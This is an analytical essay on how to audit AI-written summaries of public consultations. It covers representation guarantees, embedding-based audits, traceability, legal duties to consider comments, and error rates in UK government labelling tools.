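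De and colleagues write that all the algorithmic methods produced more representative lists than the moderators did. But by their own figures, GPT-4o's average list did slightly worse than the moderators' in one panel (0.75 against 0.74) and clearly worse in another (1.05 against 0.83).

The gap between the average and the best model-written list matters more in practice. An organiser who asks the model once gets a roughly average list. In one panel the average was 0.95, and the margin of error that De and colleagues report implies that roughly two in five individual lists failed. If the organiser had asked 100 times and kept the best list, it would have passed in every panel. The audit therefore works well as a filter on a model's drafts, although whoever chooses among many passing drafts can also choose for other reasons.

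The best model-written list beat the integer program's in three panels, tied in three, and did worse in six. A newly written question can help because it can cover what several people asked in different ways. But De and colleagues note that participants may trust a list more when it uses their own questions. They have added the audit and the question-writing tool to Stanford's online platform, which organisers have used for hundreds of deliberations in more than 50 countries.

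### Building the property in from the start

An audit can only accept or reject a finished list. Fish and colleagues try to guarantee the property while the list is being written, an approach they call generative social choice. They use the language model to predict how a given person would rate a given statement, based on what that person wrote, and to write the statement that a group of a given size would rate as highly as possible.

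For 100 people and five statements, the process works like this:

1. The model writes a statement aimed at pleasing some 20 of the 100 people as much as possible.
2. The statement goes on the list, and the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it leave the pool.
3. The model repeats this with the remaining 80, then 60, and so on until the list has five statements.

If the model answered both kinds of request perfectly, the list would satisfy a stronger property, balanced justified representation. Each statement is matched with the same number of people, and a person's v is now their rating of their matched statement, even if they prefer another. The property rules out any case in which 20 or more people all rate an alternative statement at or above some level and all have a v below that level. The alternative can be any statement, including one that nobody has thought of.

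Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy. GPT-4o wrote five statements from the answers of 100 Americans, and a second sample of 100 rated them. After matching, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a list that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing all the answers, so the improvement was modest given how much more complex the process is.

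Language models make errors, and Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, work out how the guarantee weakens as those errors grow. Suppose the only errors are that predicted ratings can be off by up to β points and that the model's statements may get as little as a share γ of the support the best possible statement would get. The guarantee then covers only groups at least 1/γ times the normal size whose members would all gain more than 2β points from the alternative. With β = 1 and γ = 0.8, a group would have to be at least 25% larger than normal, and each member would have to gain more than two points. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can improve on the 2β.

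But β and γ describe the worst error, which nobody knows for a real model. Fish and colleagues found that predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, but we can infer little about the worst error from an average.

### Statements that nobody submitted

The audit by De and colleagues compares a list only with proposals that participants submitted, so it can miss a shared concern that no single proposal captures. Suppose that six of the council's 12 residents worry about water, but two wrote about blocked drains, two about the river and two about insurance premiums. If each proposal appeals only to its own pair, none of them unites four people, and a list that omits them all still passes the audit. A proposal such as "Protect homes from flooding" might have united all six, but nobody wrote it.

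A guarantee over all possible statements would close the gap, but it is much harder to check. The auditor would have to show that there is no statement a large enough group would prefer. English has somewhat under a million words, so there are up to 10^120 sequences of 20 words. In practice an auditor would ask a language model to suggest alternatives, and a pass would mean only that the model had not found one that enough people preferred.

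Both teams had this problem. Fish and colleagues say they cannot conclusively tell whether their abortion list has the property. They tested it against the five statements on the single-prompt list, and the largest group with grounds to object had five members, far fewer than the 20 needed for the list to fail. Boehmer and colleagues wrote four lists from drug reviews and from comments on improving an American town, and tested each against 100 statements that their system had considered while writing it. Between 5% and 19% of those statements gave a large enough group grounds to object, according to ratings predicted by GPT-4o. A single such statement violates the exact requirement, so all four lists failed it. The lists that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt with the same material did worse, at 13% to 65%.

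Failure, by contrast, is easy to prove. If 20 of the 100 participants can name a statement that they all rate above every statement on the list, they have public evidence against the list without needing any software. This comes close to what Appel and colleagues mean by contestable. In their touchscreen example, a few dishonest voters could void an election, whereas a false alarm here would require a fifth of the participants. Organisers with a good list are in a worse position, because they can't prove that no better statement exists.

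Fish and colleagues therefore suggest a more modest guarantee for high-stakes decisions, under the motto "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the model's list and on one another's statements, and the organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group grounds to object.

### Whether similar wording means similar preferences

The most serious objection to the audit is that its ratings come from an embedding model, so the auditor has replaced trust in one model with trust in another.

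De and colleagues reply with two checks. First, they tested three embedding models on pairs of Quora questions that people had marked as duplicates or not. Given one pair of each kind, the models rated the duplicates as more similar about 87% of the time. Second, they scored the lists that the integer program had optimised for one embedding model with the other two models. Every list passed in every panel, and the highest score was 0.86, while random lists always scored above 1.

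The second check shows that a pass doesn't depend on one company's model, but the scores are less stable. In one panel, a list scored 0.29 with the model used to optimise it and 0.86 with another, so the largest unserved group had 5 members under the first model and 15 under the second. The check also covered only the integer program's lists. De and colleagues used the same embedding model to pick the best of GPT-4o's 100 lists and to score it, and the check doesn't show that this list would do as well under a different model.

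Neither check shows that people want what resembles their own words. Ariel Procaccia, one of the audit's designers, has since helped test whether they do. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite opinions from online deliberations in two ways. One version kept the opinion but changed the wording, and the other kept most of the wording but reversed the opinion. In one example, the writer wants something to be legal because religion has no place in politics. The reversed version, with "illegal" and "a place", scored 0.87 for similarity to the original, while the faithful paraphrase scored 0.82.

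Across 875 such cases, three widely used embedding models rated the faithful version as closer only 6% to 27% of the time. The best model tested did so 48% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. On real votes, where people who agree often also write alike, the four models correctly identified which of two statements a person preferred 58% to 65% of the time. An OpenAI model from the same family as the one used for De and colleagues' main results scored 63%.

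An audit based on ordinary text similarity can score opposing submissions as similar, and how much this matters depends on what people submitted. It probably matters little for questions to experts. Someone who asks whether a new voting system would cost too much will likely be satisfied if the panel hears a similar question about whether it would save money, because a good answer covers both. It matters more in a consultation on a bypass, where "The bypass will cut traffic" and "The bypass will not cut traffic" share nearly all their words, but a resident who wrote one is not represented by the other. The audit could pass a list that argues the council's case in the residents' words.

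Blair and colleagues improved the ratings by retraining an embedding model on reversed and faithful pairs. This raised its accuracy on the difficult cases from 48% to 80%, but on real votes only from 65% to 69%. Fitting a simple adjustment to the participants' own votes on the topic did better on real votes, at 78%. The researchers still advise against using such a model as a basis for binding decisions.

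Asking a language model to predict each person's rating doesn't settle the matter either. Boehmer and colleagues compared two ways of prompting GPT-4o for these predictions on 51 people whose votes they knew. In 84% of cases, each method gave higher average scores to the statements a person had voted for than to those the person had voted against. But the size of that difference was only weakly correlated between the two methods across people (0.13). Boehmer and colleagues welcome this as a sign that one method can serve as an independent check on the other. But it is a problem for an audit, because two auditors who each used a respectable method could disagree about who had been left out.

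The safest course is to ask people. If participants approve or reject each item, the auditor looks for a submitted proposal that at least n/k people approve while rejecting everything on the list. Anyone with the votes can do this by counting, without a model. But voting takes participants' time, and in the 2023 Anthropic experiment each of them voted on only a small share of the statements, so most of the votes an auditor would want don't exist.

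### What a passing list can still get wrong

Justified representation does not protect groups smaller than n/k. In the council example, A, B and C were a quarter of the residents and got nothing, yet the list passed. A longer list lowers the threshold, but it also makes the test easier to pass, because each person needs only one item they like.

The test can become easy to pass, as the public constitution from the 2023 experiment shows. With 75 principles and 1,002 participants, any 14 people with a shared concern would deserve a principle. But the principles came from the statements with the broadest support, so nearly every participant must have agreed with at least one, even if only the one saying that AI should be respectful, and the constitution would almost certainly pass. Supporters of the statement on individual liberty would count as represented, even though the organisers left that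 statement out for lack of consensus.

Large groups can also be underrepresented. By proportion, half of the participants deserve half of the list, but justified representation is satisfied if they get one item. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that on a list of seven, two very popular opinions may be enough to pass, which leaves the other five places unconstrained. Boehmer and colleagues describe nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A list that gives each opinion a statement of the same length passes, though a reader would think the group was evenly split. Their balanced version would give the majority opinion nine-tenths of the space.

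Stricter properties can be hard to check. One entitles a group twice the minimum size to two items, a group three times the size to three, and so on, provided its members agree on that many. *Check, Please* (He, Vollen and Elkind, 2026) proves that checking this property is coNP-complete when ratings are based on distance, as with embeddings. An objector can prove a failure quickly by naming the underrepresented group, but unless P = NP, no method can always confirm a pass in reasonable time. The paper proposes a weaker version that considers only the closest group of each relevant size around each item left off the list. A program can check this version quickly even for large datasets, and a list that passes comes within a fixed factor of satisfying a strict version of the full property.

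A single verdict on the whole list also doesn't show who lost out. Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026), in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, cite evidence that pass-or-fail properties often fail to distinguish between lists in practice. Their method instead supposes that each item on the list costs one unit of money, paid by its supporters. It then works out what budget each person must have had to produce that list, given that the supporters of any item left off could not have afforded it with their unspent money. If some people's budgets are far larger than others', those people had more influence. The method works for any list, even if nobody knows how it was produced, but it requires data on which items each person approves.

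All these tests take the submissions as given and treat each one as a person. In the vaping consultation, an audit run before the filtering would have protected the reportedly fraudulent responses as a very large group with a shared concern. The audit by De and colleagues infers preferences only from submitted questions, so it gives no weight to people who took part but proposed nothing.

The tests also do not check whether a statement is true. They were designed for lists of questions or opinions, where an item only has to appeal to people. A synthesis also makes claims about the submissions, such as how many residents oppose the bypass and why. Suppose a model merges the residents' worries about flooding and noise into "Residents would accept the bypass if the council built drains and noise barriers". People with either worry might rate this highly, and the list would pass, even if none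 of them had said they would accept the road.

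## The view that a summary is an interpretation to be traced and contested

Some writers on public participation hold that summarising opinion means deciding what people meant, and that fair-minded readers can decide differently. On this view, a council can't prove its summary correct, but it can let readers trace every claim to the submissions, leave disagreement visible, and give people a way to object that can change the text. These writers base their standard on the questions readers can put to the council. For example, a resident who doubted that anyone had offered to accept the bypass in return for drains and noise barriers could ask which submissions contained that offer. If the council had to answer, it would soon become clear that the compromise was invented.

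Suppose a resident writes, "I could live with the road if it spared the wood." An official choosing between several routes would read this as conditional support. If the only route runs through the wood, the same sentence expresses opposition. Both readings are faithful to the words, and the right one depends on the purpose of the summary. If an auditor scored the summary against an answer key, whoever wrote the key would have to choose one reading, and readers of a published score of, say, 94% would not see that anyone had made that choice.

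### Noveck's five demands

Beth Simone Noveck, who helps train public servants to consult the public, drew up a list of demands in August 2026. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* is Noveck's argument that AI has changed what holds governments back. More of them can now afford to listen, and the difficulty is doing it well. Every summary leaves things out, and the choice of what to leave out determines what officials come to know. For the bypass consultation, Noveck's five demands would mean roughly this:

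| Demand | What the council would have to do |
|---|---|
| Fidelity to what people said | Not report someone who opposed one route as an opponent of any road |
| Plurality and disagreement preserved | Report that shopkeepers want the road and people living beside it don't, instead of "views were mixed" |
| Traceability to the evidence | Let readers get from each claim to the submissions behind it |
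| Contestability by the people represented | Correct the text when a resident shows that it misstates their view, or explain why not |
| A clear link to decisions | State what it changed because of the consultation, and why it rejected other points |

The last demand has no counterpart in an election audit. Once officials confirm who won an election, the winner takes office, but a council can publish an excellent summary of public input and still go ahead with its original plan. Noveck warns that engagement without action becomes "performative listening" and makes people cynical. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise asks that outcomes be traceable to the deliberation that produced them.

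Noveck's contestability is weaker than the property Appel and colleagues define for voting systems, because a resident may have the right to object but no evidence that the summary is wrong.

### Whether agreement is there to be found

A more radical criticism concerns the idea that submissions contain an agreement for software to find. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) examines Polis, the voting platform used in the 2023 Anthropic experiment, through its founders' talks and papers, press coverage and published data. Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, starts from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that public opinion comes out of reasoned discussion, in which people give reasons, answer one another, and may end with a view that none of them held at the start.

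Polis participants can vote on one another's statements, which are limited to 140 characters, but can't reply to them. Colin Megill, one of the founders, has said this is because voting takes so little effort that everyone can join in, and because votes without replies form a neat table of participants and statements, which machines are good at analysing. When every opinion group supports a statement, the developers speak of "finding" or "surfacing" consensus, as though it had existed before anyone looked. Connor concludes that they have turned agreement from something people reach by talking into a pattern that a computer detects, and calls the results "illusions of consensus".

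The head of a civic association near Amsterdam gave Connor the first example. The association dropped Polis after one trial because the software had reported consensus among statements that were unrelated in substance. This can easily happen when software analyzes only votes, but Connor found no other public complaint like it.

The main evidence is an experiment with Claude that the organisation behind Polis published in 2023. It used a 2018 Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, on what should change in the area. The researchers had Claude sort the residents' comments into topics and summarise them, then use the summaries to write new statements that were "likely to get consensus". One of the six statements was that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community".

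Connor compared Claude's six statements with the ten resident statements that had the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement. One resident wanted officials to abstain from voting on projects they were connected to (509 agreed, 23 disagreed). Another complained that developers with money at stake were "calling the shots" (143 to 4), and a third asked for better traffic flow, especially on Scottsville Road (612 to 29). Claude's statements don't mention any street, developers or conflicts of interest. Claude also shifted responsibility by writing mostly about what "we" should do, whereas the residents had written about what local government should do.

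This is doubtful evidence about current models. The details were lost before the last step, because the summary Claude worked from listed traffic as a point of agreement without including what people had agreed. A 2026 model that read all 896 comments at once would probably keep the reference to Scottsville Road. The researchers never showed the six statements to residents, and Connor does not claim the statements are typical of Claude.

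The comparison is also evidence against part of Connor's thesis. The residents' ten statements are a computed pattern too, but counting votes ranked the accusation against developers at the top with its anger intact. The conflict disappeared when a model rewrote what people had said.

The researchers in the experiment asked for statements that people would agree with, and vague statements easily win agreement. Almost nobody would vote against Claude's remark that "there is always room for improvement". If an auditor tests summaries by asking participants whether they agree, bland ones will do well, whichever model wrote them. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* raises the related worry that an AI system has to optimise for something, perhaps consensus, whereas democracy allows a real conflict of values to continue without a final resolution.

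Connor's argument also applies to Noveck's demands. A link from a summary to a 140-character statement leads to words that someone wrote without discussing them with anybody, and if agreement exists only where people have talked, no audit trail can supply it. But a ministry can avoid this criticism by reporting that most respondents opposed a plan, or that both groups approved a statement, without claiming that they reached an agreement.

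### What the law requires of bodies that consult

Courts already review how public bodies treat the opinions they collect, without requiring summaries of those opinions to reach a set score. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it. Levin explains in a Yale Law Journal Forum essay that for decades judges considered an agency's answers to comments when deciding whether its rule was arbitrary. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court for the first time described answering comments as a procedural duty, stating that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". Roughly, a significant comment makes a point that, if correct, would be a reason to change the rule.

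The number of people who make a point is a separate matter. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) draw on their time as federal officials who had to read and answer comments. They note that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments. Published comments on the government's main rulemaking website rose from an average of about 46,000 a year between 2000 and 2007 to 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025.

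Suppose a tool sorts 100,000 comments into support and opposition with 99% accuracy, misreading 1,000. If those are all copies of one form letter that staff have answered anyway, the agency has probably breached no duty. But if one of them contains the only objection that the agency counted the same benefit twice, and nobody answers it, a court may overturn the rule, even though the accuracy score is the same.

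Agencies are nevertheless buying or building such tools. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Sorting comments may help staff find the arguments in them, but a tally of sentiment does not fulfil an agency's duty to answer those arguments.

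English law has a similar emphasis. In *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court endorsed four requirements for a fair consultation, which go back to a 1985 case about schools in the London borough of Brent. A public body must consult while its proposal can still change, give enough information for an intelligent response, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. The fourth requirement concerns how decision-makers treat what they receive, so a minister who ignored a flawless summary would breach it, while one who worked carefully from a summary with a few minor errors might not.

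### What lawyers and officials say about AI and comments

Lawyers disagree about how much of the work of considering public comments an agency can give to a model. One post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that nothing in the APA stops agencies from using computational tools to gather and synthesise material or even to recommend a policy, though the final rule must still be reasoned, supported by evidence and responsive to significant comments. In another post on the blog, staff of Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, argue that the APA and its case law can plausibly be read to require substantive human involvement, so an agency could not delegate the whole task to a model. The two positions differ most when an official reads only the model's summary and signs a well-argued rule. Under the first, the rule would be judged mainly on its published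 reasons, and under the second, also on who did the reasoning.

Former federal officials warned in the August 2026 Bloomberg report that courts might overturn agency actions that involved AI. Agencies have to show reasoned decision-making, and Hans van Oostrom of the University of Florida told Bloomberg that people generally can't understand how current AI systems reach their conclusions. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, also reports growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Opacity alone seems a weak reason to overturn a rule, since nobody can inspect an official's thinking as they read a comment either, and courts have managed by examining the agency's stated reasons.

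According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, agencies are legally required to provide "a full analytical defense" of any model used to inform a rule. If judges applied this duty to a language model that sorts comments, the agency would have to show that the sorting was sound, which would come close to an audit requirement.

Official advice has mostly concerned older software. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, suggested years ago that agencies consider using reliable software to organise comments. Texifter, a company that sells such software, quotes ACUS as saying that agencies must consider every comment, but that a person need not read every identical copy. In October 2026 ACUS asked for views on how agencies process comments, as Marcum and Paine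 report. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for faster adoption of AI across government, and, according to Democracy Forward, the head of the federal personnel office has suggested using AI to summarise comments. In a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) opposes any use of AI in rulemaking but acknowledges that the administration already uses it.

Critics have also had to go to court to find out how agencies use AI. In October 2025, Student Defense, a legal group for students, sued the Department of Education for records of its alleged use of AI to review and answer comments. A victory would reveal how the department used AI, but would not by itself decide whether reading comments with AI counts as considering them.

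### How a traceable summary works, and what its links miss

A council could build a traceable summary in four steps:

1. Staff number the submissions, and software splits long ones into passages.
2. A model lists the points made in each passage and copies out the words that make them.
3. The model groups similar points and writes a sentence for each group.
4. Software attaches the submission numbers to the sentence, so that a reader can open the originals.

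Readers can then check any sentence without trusting the model. If they checked the invented compromise over the bypass, they would find either no source submission or submissions that don't support it.

But a link shows only that a claim has some support. Suppose 60 of 300 submissions discuss drainage. Twenty welcome the road if the council improves the drains, and 40 argue that no drains could make a road on a flood plain acceptable. The summary reads "Residents want better drainage built with the road" and links to the 20. Every link is valid, yet two-thirds of the people who raised the subject reject the road even with better drains. In Bowling Green, a link from Claude's sentence about infrastructure to the comment on Scottsville Road would also have been valid. A reader who followed such links would have had no reason to suspect that residents had also complained about conflicts of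 interest.

The council could also add links in the other direction, from each submission to the sentences that reflect it, and list the submissions that have none. It could have the model attach contrary submissions to each sentence, although a model that missed the 40 objections when writing might miss them again when searching. Even a complete set of links would not show that anyone had weighed those objections before deciding, which is what the legal duties concern. The written responses that American agencies publish are better evidence of weighing, because they state an objection and give a reason for rejecting it.

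Another safeguard is to let participants correct the draft. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch product that small groups use to record their discussions on their phones. It transcribes the conversations and identifies themes while people are still in the room, so they can challenge and refine its interpretation. The company claims almost 3,000 projects in two years.

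Asking participants to check a draft summary suits a meeting better than a consultation with 10,000 written responses. In a consultation that large, a participant can tell whether the draft misstates their own view, but not whether it gives that view the right weight against 9,999 others. The people who return to check a draft are also likely to be the most committed. Nor can their corrections make up for the people who never took part. As Consultation Guru points out, analysing the responses more accurately doesn't make the group that responded representative.

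### Who decides whether an objection succeeds

The election scholars do not discuss this view, but their work supports an objection to it. If the council must explain its summary but no test exists that the summary could fail, the council decides whether its own explanation is good enough. A complaints process that can dismiss every objection is, in the terms Jamroga and colleagues use, an audit that accepts everything. For example, if a resident complains that the summary ignores the flood plain, the council can end the complaint by replying that it considered the point and found it adequately covered.

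AI makes the objection more pressing because a model can write a courteous, specific answer to each of 100,000 comments whether or not an official has thought about any of them. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that unless agencies' incentives change, greater capacity may bring better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. A third Notice & Comment post concedes that officials may already be attached to their proposals before comments arrive, and argues that extensive use of AI could make this far worse.

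Defenders of the view can reply that someone other than the operator can be the judge. When an American agency claims to have answered a significant comment, a court decides whether it did, and can set the rule aside if it did not. The court needs only a record of the comments and the agency's reasons, not a numerical pass mark.

They can also accept tests that a summary can fail, without accepting that any test proves it right. A summary fails on any reading if it makes a claim that no submission supports, or cites someone who said the opposite. NCDD, a network of people who run public dialogues, describes a stricter proposal in *What Carnegie California Says About AI's Role in Public Deliberation*. Weinberg, who wrote the Carnegie article, notes that summarisation tools tend to smooth over disagreement and drop views that few people hold. The proposed remedies include review by participants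 and independent testing that treats the loss of dissenting voices as disqualifying. This gives the election scholars much of what they want, although the testers would still have to agree on which voices were dissenting and when a summary had lost them.

The reply works only where an outside judge exists. Even then, lawsuits are slow and expensive, and somebody has to notice the unanswered comment first. The APA binds federal agencies, not companies, so if Anthropic or OpenAI asks the public how its models should behave, the APA gives participants no right to have a judge review whether the company considered their answers. A company could appoint an independent reviewer and agree in advance to accept the reviewer's findings. Without a check like this, the company still judges its own summary, however many links it provides.

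## The view that the binding result should be a count

An auditor's job would be easier if the binding result were a count. On this view, language models may help people write and translate their submissions and help officials sort them, but the outcome should rest on votes or labels that anyone can recount. A written synthesis can accompany the count but is not binding.

This position is an inference from the election scholars' standard, and no school of thought has formed around it. Some organisations already build tools that rely on counts. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, ranks statements by participants' votes. In Britain, the Incubator for AI, a government unit that makes software for civil servants, and the Department for Transport have each built a tool that labels every response to a consultation and counts the labels. None of the three argues that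 such a count should bind anyone.

### Why summaries of summaries don't add up

Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 submissions and divides them into 100 batches of 100. A model summarises each batch, leaving out any theme with fewer than five mentions, and then summarises the 100 summaries.

Four people in each of 100 batches mention noise, for a total of 400. No batch summary mentions noise, so it can't appear in the final text, however well the model writes it. Parking comes up 40 times in each of five batches and nowhere else, for a total of 200 people, and it does appear in the final text. Batches can easily be this uneven if staff file submissions in order of arrival and a residents' association sends in its members' letters together.

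If each batch produced a tally instead, most tallies would read "noise 4, parking 0" and five would read "noise 4, parking 40". The totals would be 400 for noise and 200 for parking. Tallies can be added together, and a threshold doesn't cause that damage if staff apply it after the addition.

Shuffling the submissions first would help. Noise would then reach five mentions in about 37 of the 100 batches and parking in about five, so both would survive in the right order. But a concern that 50 people raised would still almost certainly disappear. Real models don't apply a fixed threshold, which makes their omissions harder to predict.

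### Counting votes on statements

In the first kind of countable design, participants vote on short statements. Polis scores a statement by multiplying its level of agreement in each opinion group, as in the 2023 Anthropic experiment. With few votes, a raw percentage is unreliable, so the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* suggests adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes. If A is the number of people in a group who agree and V is the number who voted, the score is

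score = (A₁ + 1)/(V₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(V₂ + 2) × … with one factor for each group

A group that hasn't voted on a statement counts as 50% in favour of it. If only three people in each of two groups have seen a late statement, and all six support it, it scores 4/5 × 4/5 = 0.64.

Take two statements about the bypass, with 98 voters in one group and 18 in the other:

| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | All voters | Score |
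|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start building this year | 89 of 98 agree | 7 of 18 agree | 83% | 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 |
| Wait for a flood survey | 69 of 98 agree | 13 of 18 agree | 71% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

A plain majority count puts building first, and the group score puts the survey first.

The groups are a modelling choice, however. There is no one "right way" to detect them, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group*, and organisers could also define them by people's answers to a few chosen statements. Suppose this split the same 116 people into two groups of 58, and in each group 48 people favoured building and 41 favoured waiting. Building would now score 0.67 and waiting would still score 0.49, so the order would reverse even though nobody had changed a vote.

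Remesh, which the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group instead of the product of the groups' rates. Organisers usually fix the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. Fixed groups are easier to audit because nobody can adjust them after seeing the votes. If software forms the groups, the organisers could at least publish the plain totals next to the scores and show whether the top statements still rank highest under other reasonable groupings.

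### Counting labels that a model assigns

People who answer a consultation in their own words cast no votes, so in the second kind of design a model turns the text into something countable. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT, has published a record of how the Incubator for AI's tool, Consult, does this. The AI part is an open-source package called ThemeFinder. Leaving out some preparation, the process has five steps:

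1. A model reads the responses in batches and lists the themes in each batch.
2. It merges the lists into one and rewords the themes neutrally.
3. Officials edit the list.
4. The model reads every response again, separately, and marks the themes it mentions.
5. Software adds up the marks.

In the first two steps, a theme can drop out as the lists shrink, as it can in any summary of summaries. The last two steps avoid this problem because the label on one response doesn't depend on the other responses, so staff can count in batches of any size and get the same total. A critic who doubts a total can open the responses behind it and point to any wrong labels.

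The Department for Transport's tool works in much the same way but has more safeguards at the start. It runs a model over the responses several times, in a different random order each time, and keeps a separate list of rare themes that might matter for policy. It then labels a response with a theme only if most of several models agree. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) reports that the Canadian government has also used models on this scale, with four of them looking for common themes in 64,600 responses.

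### What labelling errors do to the totals

Suppose 500 of 10,000 submissions mention flooding. The model correctly labels 90% of these as mentioning flooding, but also applies that label to 5% of the other 9,500.

reported share = 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925

The ministry would report 9.25%, almost twice the true share. The model labelled about 95% of the submissions correctly, yet more than half of its 925 flooding labels are wrong, because only a small share of the submissions are about flooding.

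Errors can also change the order of themes. Suppose 8% of submissions mention noise, and the model again catches 90% of them but wrongly labels only 1% of the rest. The model would report noise at 8.1%, behind flooding, although more people raised noise.

If auditors know the two error rates, they can reverse the calculation. With r for the reported share, c for the share of true cases the model catches, and f for the share of other submissions it wrongly labels,

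true share = (r − f) / (c − f) = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

Epidemiologists correct the results of imperfect medical tests in the same way. The correction is sensitive to f. Auditors would estimate the true share at 6.1% if they put f at 4% instead of 5%, and at 3.9% if they put it at 6%. To estimate f to within one percentage point, they would have to read roughly 1,800 submissions that don't mention flooding. They could check for every other theme as they read, so the work wouldn't multiply with the number of themes.

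An ordinary margin of error doesn't cover any of this. The Department for Transport's tool gives each share a confidence interval, which shows how much the share would vary across comparable sets of responses. In the flooding example, the interval would run from about 8.7% to 9.8% and exclude the true figure.

### How well the UK government's tools label responses

The government plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing, and officials have already used it on 38 live consultations. The published evaluations mostly measure how well the tools' labels match those of human reviewers, using a number called the F1 score. It combines the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found with the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer accepted:

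F1 = 2 / (1/share found + 1/share accepted)

If a reviewer gives a response the labels A and C and the tool gives it only A, the shares are 1/2 and 1, and the score is 2/3. The evaluators average the score over all responses.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe the first live test, on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures. Six officials divided the responses among themselves, reviewed the themes Consult had assigned and changed any they disagreed with. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a much larger test, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses, on a consultation about disability benefits. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports two kinds of test of the department's own tool. In one, reviewers corrected the tool's labels. In the other,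 which the department calls blind, people had labelled the responses without seeing the tool's work.

| Test | Reviewers saw the tool's labels | Responses left unchanged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 60% | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 73% | 0.82 |
| Transport tool, live consultations | Yes | Not given | 0.93 |
| Transport tool, blind test | No | Does not apply | 0.75 |

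The gap between 0.93 and 0.75 is a reason to doubt the other figures. People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay near it, which the department calls anchoring bias. Anchoring may explain only part of the gap, because the two tests used different questions, but both Consult tests were also open to this bias. In the disability test, the median reviewer spent 19 seconds on a response.

The Incubator for AI makes the stronger claim that, in that test, Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. Two reviewers who labelled the same responses scored only 0.71 against each other, but both had started from Consult's labels. Two reviewers who each make a few different changes to the same labels will usually differ more from each other than from the original labels, even if those labels are no better than either could have produced alone. The result is still some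 evidence for Consult, since reviewers who had all spotted the same mistakes would have agreed with each other more than with Consult.

Blind comparisons are fairer, and their results are mixed. DSIT reports an early test in which two policy advisers matched a senior colleague's choice of themes 70% to 73% of the time, and the AI, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, matched it 62% of the time. The advisers matched each other only 62% of the time. The Department for Transport found that its tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another, on the questions where it could compare them. Newer models may do better, but a recount of labels will be less exact than a recount of ballots as long as careful readers disagree this often.

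Makinson and colleagues conclude that the reviewers' changes hardly affected the ranking of themes, which they regard as more important for policy than exact totals. They illustrate this with a question that had ten themes, named here only by letter. These are the top three:

| Theme | Consult's count | Wrong labels removed | Missing labels added | Reviewers' count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 84 | 16 | 250 |
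| B | 277 | 18 | 70 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 2 | 35 | 142 |

No theme moved by more than one place, but Consult put A first by 41 responses and the reviewers put B first by 79. If the outcome was the concern raised by the most people, Consult's result was wrong, and a risk-limiting audit is designed to catch that error.

The same figures show that a single error rate for the whole tool can't be used to correct totals, because Consult, by the reviewers' judgement, caught 94% of the responses that mentioned A but only 79% of those that mentioned B. An average F1 score doesn't separate missed labels from false ones, so it can't provide the two rates that the correction needs. In both Consult tests, reviewers added far more labels than they removed (19,047 against 6,498 in the disability test), so Consult's raw totals probably tend to be too low, unlike the total in the flooding example.

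The evaluators also tested some things lightly or not at all. They checked for bias against disabled respondents and found almost none, but their ranking comparison left out themes that fewer than 5% of responses mentioned, although false labels can distort small themes most. When two people reviewed each campaign response, Consult scored between 0.42 and 0.46 against them, and they scored about 0.48 against each other. In a later round with single reviewers, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI finds this encouraging, but such a large jump could also mean that the themes had changed or that the later reviewers accepted more of what they saw.

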